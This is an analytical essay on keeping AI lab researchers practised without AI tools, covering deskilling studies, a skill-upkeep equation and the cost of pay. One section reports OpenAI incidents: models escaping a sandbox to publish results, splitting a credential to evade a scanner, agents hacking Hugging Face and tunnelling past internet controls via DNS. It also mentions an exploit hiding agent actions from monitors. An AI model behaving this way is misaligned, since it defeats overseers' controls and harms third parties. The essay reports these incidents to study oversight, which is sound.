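# The cost of keeping AI researchers practised without AI tools, and the competitive pressure to stop paying it

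## What an AI-free research reserve is and what it is for

An AI-free research reserve is a group of researchers, or a share of researchers' working time, that an AI laboratory sets aside for regular practice without AI tools, so that research can continue if the laboratory has to stop using them. Laboratories that might want one include OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable ("frontier") AI models and whose staff use those models to write code, run experiments and look for faults. A withdrawal is a period in which a laboratory cannot or will not use its AI tools because of an incident, a loss of trust, an official order or an outage. Unassisted practice is real research or engineering that people do without AI to maintain their skills.

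An AI-free research reserve matters now because researchers use AI regularly and laboratories sometimes have reason to switch it off.

### How much of the work runs through AI

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude, the company's model, in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. These figures were self-reported by staff who were not anonymous and were describing their employer's product. Anthropic cites work by METR, a research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. Company records also suggest a productivity gain, since the number of code changes each engineer merged per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation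 adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But this figure measures volume, and some of those changes were surely trivial.

A laboratory could do without some of that 59%. Employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as dashboards, documentation and exploratory runs, would not have been done without Claude. Multiplying the two self-reported averages gives a rough, illustrative split. About 16% of all work is extra that a laboratory could drop if it withdrew Claude, and about 43% is work that people now do with Claude but would still have to do without it. More than half of the respondents also said that they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so in 2025 most of them were still following what the model did.

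By June 2026 at least one team had gone much further. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) describes the Claude Code team, whose engineering Fung directs. Claude has a part in every commit (a saved change to the code) by default, and Fung could not recall an exception in the previous four months. Using Claude Code is one of the team's non-negotiable rules. The team makes the tool, so it is probably an extreme case. Claude's part in a commit can also be anything from a one-line suggestion to an entire feature.

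If the model were withdrawn, the team's new habits would matter more than the headline rate. Engineers who want to know why some code is the way it is ask Claude before they look for the person who wrote it. Claude checks style, catches bugs and adds tests, while human reviewers concentrate on issues such as security and legal risk. Product managers write code. Without the model, such a team would work more slowly and lose its usual way of finding out how its own software works, and some of its newer programmers might not be able to program at all.

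### What OpenAI switched off in 2026

OpenAI restricted the use of its own models at least three times in 2026. The first restriction applied to a model designed to work alone for very long stretches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of July 20, describes what the model did during limited internal use. OpenAI had told it to report a result only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran, and then posted the result publicly on GitHub, a code-hosting site. In another case, a scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and rebuilt it at run time so that the scanner never processed it whole. OpenAI paused internal deployment, wrote new tests based on these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It had restored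 limited access several weeks before publishing the post.

A wider restriction followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier-model inference (running a trained model) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more restricted form, then cleared workloads one by one; on August 18 a significant number were still waiting. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and product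 work continued.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into machine addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

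OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its employees were using its models for practical work as a normal stage of deployment, and the company was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools.

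It is less clear which systems stayed available in September. Taken literally, OpenAI's wording means the stop did not cover its weaker models, or its strongest ones when they only answered in text. But in its October statement, OpenAI referred to resuming "internal inference" of frontier models and did not mention tools, so the stop may have been broader in practice.

None of these episodes was a full withdrawal, which makes a reserve harder to justify. A laboratory that distrusts its newest model can go back to an older one. For most incidents, that will be cheaper than keeping people in practice without any AI, and it needs no preparation. A reserve is useful only when the older model can't be used either, because of a total outage, an order that covers every model, or a loss of trust that spreads from one model to others trained in the same way. Such cases are plausible. The September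 fault lay in OpenAI's network controls as well as in the agent's behaviour, so the company's response extended well beyond the run that had gone wrong.

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, so AI did part of the work of making it safe to use AI again. In August OpenAI had already written that it expected models soon to drive most security work, "including defending against other models". A laboratory that did not trust its agents to look for flaws in the systems containing them would need people able to do that work.

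### What a reserve could do in a withdrawal

Repair is therefore the most urgent job a reserve could do, and perhaps the one with the strongest case. Business Standard reports that in the September incident the run failed to stop automatically when it should have, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Practised people might have shortened the confusion, though they would not have fixed the badly designed stop rule. In a stricter withdrawal of AI tools, they would be the only ones able to trace the fault and fix it.

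Checking AI work takes much the same skill, and staff need it even while AI tools are available. In OpenAI's monitoring system, automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. If the investigators flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they have to be able to read an agent's commands without preparation and judge them quickly. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by using Claude heavily. One of its security engineers recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever "in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would recognise as a problem.

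The main purpose of a reserve appears to be continuing research, but how much it could continue depends on what the laboratory has withdrawn. AI researchers study models as well as using them as tools. If a laboratory stops using AI assistants but leaves its experiments running, practised staff can carry on, more slowly. In September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which would have left a reserve with smaller models, existing data, theory and the upkeep of infrastructure. When OpenAI moved work into its secured environments in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment workloads. A small reserve would need similar priorities, preferably settled by managers beforehand.

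The reserve's remaining job is to teach. If AI tools were withdrawn for only a few days, there would be no time for this. If they were withdrawn for months, most of a laboratory's staff would be relearning how to work unaided, and the reserve might do more good by helping them than by doing its own research. Staff seem to turn to colleagues for help less than they used to. One Anthropic employee said that 80 to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they learned faster this way.

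### Four forms of reserve

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory with 1,000 researchers spends 5% of its research time on unassisted practice, or 50 person-years each year. It could use that time in quite different ways.

The laboratory could set up a dedicated unit of 50 people who never use AI tools. They would be in full practice on the day AI tools were withdrawn, and managers would know whom to call. But if AI has helped to write nearly all of the laboratory's code, a unit that works separately on its own hand-written projects will not know the systems it has to repair. It would need to work regularly on the main codebase without AI, which is slower and more annoying than working on a fresh project.

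Rotation avoids some of this. With the same budget, 200 people a year could each spend three months working unaided and then return to their teams. They would arrive knowing the current systems and go back able to teach. However, only 50 of them would be working unaided at any time, and the others would have gone up to nine months without that practice. Whether that is too long depends on how fast research skill fades.

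The laboratory could instead ask everyone to give up AI for one working day in twenty, roughly a day a month. This reaches all 1,000 people and suits the skill of checking AI work, which every team uses. It also gives the shallowest practice, because a day is long enough to fix a bug or write an analysis but not to take a research problem from idea to result. People will also be tempted to save their easy tasks for the AI-free day.

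An outside pool would consist of academics, contractors or former employees whom the laboratory pays to be available. The laboratory's own researchers would not have to spend time practising without AI, and outsiders can be blunt about what they find. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review, including an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The review shows that outside checking is useful, but not that outsiders could take over a laboratory's research at short notice. They would need access to secret code and time to learn it. They would also have to keep practising without AI themselves, which is not assured when their own employers are adopting the same tools.

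A dedicated unit or a rotation would probably work best for repair, since both produce people who have recently done long stretches of difficult work without AI. A fixed share of everyone's time is more useful for everyday supervision. A laboratory could combine these approaches.

### Practice that already exists

Some people in the industry already practise without AI on their own initiative. In Anthropic's interviews, some engineers said they sometimes deliberately work without Claude. One said they occasionally do so to stay sharp, even on problems Claude could certainly solve. Anthropic does not report how many said this. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and it warns that staff with strong opinions about Claude, positive or negative, may have been more likely to take part.

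Not all of their colleagues saw the point. One admitted to "atrophying" as a software engineer but thought the skills could come back if they were ever needed. Another rejected the worry about getting rusty because it assumes that coding will someday return to what it was, which this engineer did not expect. These are the survey's two best objections to a reserve. If skills do come back quickly, a laboratory needs only a plan for a few slow weeks. The second objection is weaker, because losing AI tools even temporarily can do harm. Addy Osmani, also an engineer at Anthropic, by contrast expects unused skills to go, and sooner than people guess, according to TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away*. He is not against coding agents and uses them for much of his own work.

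In *No AI Fridays*, an undated and half-joking web page, lazilyevaluated proposes a more organised version of the habit, in which software teams turn off their AI assistants for one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. The page lists only one adopter, the web-development project htmx, whose self-described chief executive "mandated" the practice, so it does not show that the idea has spread widely. The rules also let participants keep automated tools that review their handwritten code. This may be good for learning, but it would prepare teams poorly for a withdrawal that also removed the reviewing tools.

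On the page, lazilyevaluated argues that if AI brings such large gains, a firm can easily spare one day a week to limit the damage. A firm that has gained a lot can spare more, but it also gives up more by working a day without AI, because AI would have added more to that day's work. A day a week is also 20% of working time, four times the share in the example above.

Private habits of working without AI tools do not amount to a reserve, because nobody records who practises or on what, so a laboratory could not plan around them. An engineer who occasionally writes a function by hand may be no use when a training cluster has to be restarted without an agent's help.

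### How the reserve relates to the alignment tax

In AI safety, the alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay that a developer accepts to make an AI system safer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped spread the term in a 2019 talk that separated the task of reducing the tax from that of getting developers to accept it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is how much worse an aligned model performs than an unaligned one would. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

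OpenAI's measures of August 2026 are examples of such taxes, if the term is used loosely to cover security and monitoring as well as alignment itself. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The engineering work resembles a development tax, and the delays resemble a time-to-deployment tax. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored inference. This is closest to a performance tax, because the laboratory gets less work out of the same machines.

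An AI-free reserve imposes no performance tax, because it leaves the models unchanged. Its members' pay looks like a development tax. Losing the research they would have produced with AI tools (their forgone output) delays the next model a little, which acts like a time-to-deployment tax. The comparison is helpful up to this point, and Christiano's two tasks carry over directly, since one can ask how to make a reserve cheaper and what would induce a laboratory to pay for it.

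The comparison with an alignment tax fails in one important respect. A reserve makes it easier to stop using a model, whereas an alignment tax goes towards making the model itself safer. This makes a reserve more like a safety margin, which is capacity beyond normal needs that an organisation keeps in case something goes wrong. A hospital's backup generator, for example, keeps the hospital running during a power cut but doesn't make the grid more reliable.

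A reserve can therefore improve safety only by changing managers' decisions. Managers who know that some research can continue without AI may pause a suspect system sooner, or leave it off longer while they look for the fault. But they might also hand even more of the laboratory's work to AI because they believe they could always take it back.

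## How much practice without AI keeps research skill alive

The cost of a reserve depends first on how much unassisted practice people need. A laboratory would hardly notice the expense of an hour a month per researcher, but few would consider giving up half the working week. No study has measured how fast researchers at frontier AI laboratories lose their skills while working with AI, or how fast they regain them. Any figure therefore has to come from studies of other groups, mostly doctors, programmers, pilots and people paid to solve puzzles.

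People may be unable to work without AI because they have lost a skill or because they never had it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of a skill "de-skilling" and describes the remedy, restoring the practice that AI displaced, as straightforward in principle. Someone who never learned the skill needs teaching, which probably takes longer and also takes up a colleague's time. A laboratory is likely to have both kinds of staff, since some programmed for years before AI assistants existed and others have barely worked without one.

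### Experienced doctors who started using AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

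These doctors still practised often without AI, which is worrying for anyone planning a reserve. After the AI arrived, they did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without it. If they really lost skill within three months despite that much practice, one AI-free day a month would be far too little.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost so much skill. The study was observational, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and doctors in a busier clinic may have hurried. Even with the AI switched on, doctors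 found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. A change in the patients or the pace of work could explain this, though it could also mean that the doctors had become less careful in general.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections, including that the secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is only half convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which is sizeable but narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients, did stay the same.

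Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention, and a researcher who knows that no AI will catch a mistake might recover fairly quickly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that before-and-after comparisons can't settle this, because they mix lost skill with changes in effort, changes in the cases people handle, and anything else that happened in the meantime. The paper proposes giving a tool to teams in random order and testing them at intervals with the tool switched off. A laboratory with dozens of teams could run such a trial internally.

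The results of a Norwegian trial are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

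Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after AI had been removed altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may end once people stop using the tool. That would be good news for a laboratory facing a long period without AI. It is less helpful for the first few days, when staff would have to trace a fault. The experienced doctors' results after the removal are averages over 47 to 260 examinations each, so a bad first week would not show up in them. The AI also did not improve these doctors' performance while they had it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

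Programmers have been through one real withdrawal of an AI tool, when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 GitHub users. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers worked slightly more slowly on routine tasks, while less experienced ones worked faster and wrote better code. But people had been using ChatGPT for only a few months, and it was a chatbot that gave them snippets of code. Losing an agent that has written most of a codebase would surely be harder.

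### Skills that never form

Experiments on learning are easier to run than experiments on forgetting, and their results are clearer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and all of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

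The participants failed to acquire a skill, but they were not novices in general. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Their position is common in a laboratory, where the software changes every week and a senior researcher who lets AI handle a new system never gets to know it. If AI tools were withdrawn, such a person might still program well but be unable to repair the training cluster. Unassisted practice on old or artificial problems would not prevent this.

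How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal. Four participants had it write everything and pasted in the result. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so keener participants may simply have asked better questions.

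*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and draws a similar distinction on a much larger scale. Programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same assisted work as those who use it alongside practice, but the two groups differ in the skill they acquire. Managers could easily miss this difference until the tools were gone.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Laboratory staff have more reason than paid online workers to take the exercise seriously, but they also have deadlines, so a manager who schedules 5% of the year for unassisted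 practice should expect to get less.

Other randomised trials found effects within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5 and some without, and then everyone did three more without help. Those who had lost access to GPT-5 solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. In a second experiment that corrected the problem, the two groups solved 71% and 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

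Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had had more unaided practice by the time of the test, and the AI group had got used to quick answers, so the AI group's worse results look like an effect of switching to unaided work. Participants were also paid the same however they did, so they lost no money by giving up. In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. With only three problems, the test was too short to show how soon the slump would have passed.

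Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy AI hints. Speed rose by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute among people who never had AI, 1.66 among those offered expensive hints and 1.32 among those offered cheap ones. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-hint groups was statistically weak, and all three groups ended with the same accuracy. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for that share and for initial ability. If this holds for research, a rule that staff try a problem before asking the model would provide some practice at little cost.

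Wu and colleagues also found that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A laboratory therefore can't tell from assisted work who would be useful if AI were withdrawn, and has to test people without it.

None of these trials followed people for months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of them and concludes that they do not by themselves establish durable loss of skill. There is even less evidence about whole workforces. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skill formation, because records of AI use capture what people produce and do not measure what they could do alone.

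### What fades first and how fast it returns

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 paper by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combined results from 53 articles. Skill fell further the longer people went without practice, and after more than a year the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is large. Physical skills held up better than cognitive ones. Many of the studies were of people who had only recently been trained, so someone with twenty years' experience would probably lose less.

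Pilots are a closer comparison, because they spend most of a flight supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or noticing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

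In AI research, the equivalent of hand-flying may be writing a loop or reading an error message, and experienced researchers will probably keep those skills. The harder skill is knowing what state an experiment is in and which of its results to distrust, which is also most of what a researcher would need if AI tools were withdrawn. The pilots' results suggest that such skills depend partly on how people behave while the automation is running. Researchers get some practice when they follow an AI agent's work closely, but not when they approve it unread.

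Even experienced workers can lose routine skills if they go long enough without using them. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* described a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several ordinary tasks.

Numerical rates of skill decay are hard to find. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits one model of forgetting to four cases and gets rates that differ about 25-fold, with pilots' motor skills fading slowly and exam knowledge quickly. Each rate is chosen to make the model reproduce a single observed decline, so the rates are not independent measurements. One of the four declines is the Polish colonoscopy result, which the model treats entirely as forgetting. The spread is still a reason not to assume a single rate for "research skill", which includes abilities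 as different as remembering a command and judging an idea.

Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn material faster than they first learned it. This supports the Anthropic engineer's view that lapsed skills would come back if needed. But we can't tell from it whether they would come back in three days or three months, and that difference is crucial when a broken system needs repair.

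### Why more reliable AI calls for more deliberate practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, describe the upkeep of skill with a simple equation. They consider a worker who does a task less well than the AI does when it functions. The firm chooses h, the share of the work that it routes through the person. The AI fails, or is unavailable, with probability π. Two forces then act on the worker's skill in each period, both in proportion to the gap between the worker and the AI:

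- Skill erodes at the rate γ(1 − h)(1 − π), because the AI is working and the person is leaving it to get on with the job. The erosion rate γ sets how fast this happens.
- Skill grows at the rate φhπ(1 − π), because an engaged person learns from working with the AI and from taking over when it fails. The learning rate is φ.

Skill holds steady when the two are equal. The factor (1 − π) cancels, which leaves φhπ = γ(1 − h), and therefore

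h = γ/(φπ + γ).

In one of their examples, Singh and colleagues set γ at 0.3, φ at 0.5 and π at 0.45, which gives a threshold of 0.3/(0.225 + 0.3), or about 0.57. If the AI improves until it fails 5% of the time (π = 0.05), the threshold rises to 0.3/(0.025 + 0.3), or about 0.92. The table gives the illustrative arithmetic for these two failure rates and one in between.

| AI failure rate (π) | Share of work that keeps skill steady (h) | Skill gap after one period with no engagement | Skill gap after one period with full engagement |
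|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 16.5% wider | 12.4% narrower |
| 20% | 75% | 24.0% wider | 8.0% narrower |
| 5% | 92% | 28.5% wider | 2.4% narrower |

This is because an engineer whose assistant fails every other time has to keep taking over, and so stays able to do it. As failures become rare, this practice disappears and the firm has to arrange it. In the last row, a worker who falls behind for one period would need more than ten periods of full engagement to return to the starting point, so keeping a skill is much easier than rebuilding it.

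This depends heavily on the assumption that people learn from the AI's failures. Singh and colleagues also consider other assumptions, including that people learn by working beside a functioning AI. In that case, with the same values of γ and φ, the threshold is 37.5% however reliable the AI is. It is an open question which assumption fits research better, though Shen and Tamkin's debugging results suggest that people learn something from sorting out errors.

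The variable h covers careful review, verification and cases that the AI passes to a person, so a researcher who checks everything a model produces can have a high h and no AI-free hours. A threshold of 92% means the person should be involved in nearly all of the work, but most of that involvement can happen while the AI is running. The threshold also doesn't show what a profit-seeking firm would choose to pay for.

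The equation also applies only to researchers below the AI's level. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above that level keeps their skill without effort. This simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful in practice, since a senior researcher with better judgement than the model could surely get worse without practice.

As an illustration, we can extend the model to deliberate practice by treating an AI-free day as a planned failure, though Singh and colleagues do not do this. If the AI fails 5% of the time and the laboratory also switches it off for 5% of the remaining time, the effective failure rate is about 10%, and the threshold falls from 92% to 86%. Switching it off for 20% of the remaining time lowers the threshold to 71%. This suggests that AI-free time makes up for some inattention during the rest of the week, but that a few days a year are not enough for people who otherwise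 delegate everything.

### A working range

For the cost estimates, it is reasonable to assume that each person in the reserve spends 5% to 20% of working time on unassisted practice, with 10% as the central figure. That is roughly one day a month at the low end, two days a month in the middle and one day a week at the high end. These figures are a judgement, because none of the studies compared different amounts of practice.

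The low figure suits researchers who learned their work before AI and still read what it produces. The pilots kept their manual skills with little practice, and the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss. Less than a day a month might be enough for these researchers, but it would leave long gaps between sessions and little chance to work on the laboratory's current systems. The high figure is for researchers who are still learning the skill, or whose teams delegate so much to AI that ordinary work gives them no practice.

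Taken at face value, the Polish result is a reason to reject the whole range, because those doctors did worse even though they worked without AI in 47% of their examinations. A part-time scheme would then waste money, and the laboratory should instead pay for a dedicated unit that never uses AI. The Norwegian trial and the doubts about the Polish patients make this reading less likely but don't rule it out.

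The amount of research time the laboratory gives up also depends on how many people practise. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of its 1,000 researchers do. If they spend 10% of their time practising, they use 50 person-years annually, or 5% of all research time, the same as in the earlier example. At 5% of their time they use 25 person-years, and at 20% they use 100, so the range to use in later estimates is 2.5% to 10% of the laboratory's research time.

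## What the staff cost in pay

A 1,000-researcher laboratory that spends 5% of its time on unassisted practice uses 50 person-years annually. The cost of those years depends on how much a frontier researcher is paid. The best public evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has also filed, but confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

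### Pay per employee at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had around 5,300 employees and spent $1.711 billion on personnel from July to September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is about $1.29 million per employee at an annual rate. The total includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and about $1.1 billion in stock. Excluding stock, the annual figure is roughly $460,000 per employee. This is plausible given that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and the chief financial officer $706,250, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

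The average covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Researchers probably cost more than the average, but the filing does not show how much more. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that the filing does not disclose how employees' stock wealth is distributed, and that administrative staff received stock too.

There are two reasons to think $1.29 million is too low. The smaller one is that the calculation uses the number of employees at the end of the quarter, as Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* points out. Anthropic was hiring quickly, so its average headcount for the quarter was lower. Its headcount grew by about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If that growth was steady, the average for the quarter was about 4,700 people and the annual cost was about $1.45 million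 per person.

The bigger problem is stock that Anthropic had promised but not yet recorded as an expense. Much of it is restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after working for a set time. These units also depended on the share offering going ahead, so Anthropic had recorded no expense for them by June 30 and planned to start in the quarter when the offering closed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts their remaining expense at $23.7 billion, over a weighted average of 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that would be about $11 billion a year, or $2.1 million per employee, and would bring the total per employee to around $3.4 million. This estimate is crude, because the expense won't be spread evenly and some of the units belong to people who are not employees, but it suggests that the recorded figure could be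 less than half of the full one.

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per worker in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, which cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of data OpenAI had shared with investors. Salaries are additional. OpenAI advertised one senior post, Head of Preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports. If OpenAI's costs per employee other than stock are similar to Anthropic's $460,000, its average employee costs nearly $2 million.

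The estimates here use $1.5 million as a cautious central figure for one person's total annual cost, and $3.5 million as a high one. Both figures include a small allowance for offices, equipment and recruitment.

### Figures to leave out of the average

Some reported packages are far larger. Meta offered senior AI researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and, in rare cases, as much as $1 billion. One researcher whom Meta had reportedly hired for more than $1 billion left after a year, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. A package of $1 billion would pay for 50 people at $1.5 million each for more than 13 years. Laboratories make such offers to win particular people from rivals, whereas a reserve needs only competent researchers who know the laboratory's systems.

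Employees' accumulated wealth is also easy to mistake for their annual cost. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* divides the company's outstanding employee stock and options by its headcount and gets nearly $44 million per employee, at a share price of $83. That is the value of awards built up over several years, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options, and much of it comes from the rise in the share price.

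Public employers pay far less. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or about $85,000 to $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound. In 2025 the US government capped pay on its main civil-service scale at $195,200. Established computer-science professors at American research universities often earn between $100,000 and $250,000, and postdoctoral researchers usually earn well under $100,000. None of these jobs comes with stock. If a senior public researcher earns $200,000 and the employer spends another 50% on pension, payroll taxes, space and administration, the total cost is $300,000, a fifth of the central figure for a frontier laboratory.

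### How to avoid counting the same people twice

Pay is an added cost only if the laboratory hires people it would not otherwise have employed. A laboratory that moves existing staff into AI-free work pays them as before, and what it loses is research. There are therefore two separate sums:

- For existing staff, the cost is the value of what they would have produced with AI, less the value of what they produce without it.
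- For extra staff, the cost is their pay, less the value of what they produce without AI.

Suppose a researcher produces work worth $3 million a year with AI and $1 million without. Moving 50 existing researchers to unassisted work then costs the laboratory $100 million a year in lost output. Their $75 million in pay is not an extra cost, because the laboratory was already paying it. If the laboratory instead hires 50 extra people at $1.5 million each to work without AI, it pays them $75 million a year and they produce work worth $50 million, so the net cost is $25 million.

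The favourable figure for extra hires is correct only if the laboratory would not have hired them for ordinary work, perhaps because it had no more computing power for them to use. If it could have hired those 50 people and given them AI tools, it has given up $2 million of work from each, just as if it had moved existing staff.

Computing costs need to be counted with the same care. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it spends more than $2.2 million a year for each current employee, well above their recorded pay. But Anthropic says it has consistently had less computing power than its customers want. If the total is fixed, 50 extra researchers do not increase the bill, but they use machines their colleagues would have used. The laboratory should count the experiments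 those colleagues could not run as lost research.

A laboratory might also move 50 experienced people into the reserve and hire replacements. The added cost is then the replacements' pay, and the only research lost is the difference between what the newcomers do and what the experienced staff would have done. In exchange, the laboratory gets a reserve of people who already know the code.

### Whether AI-free posts need higher pay

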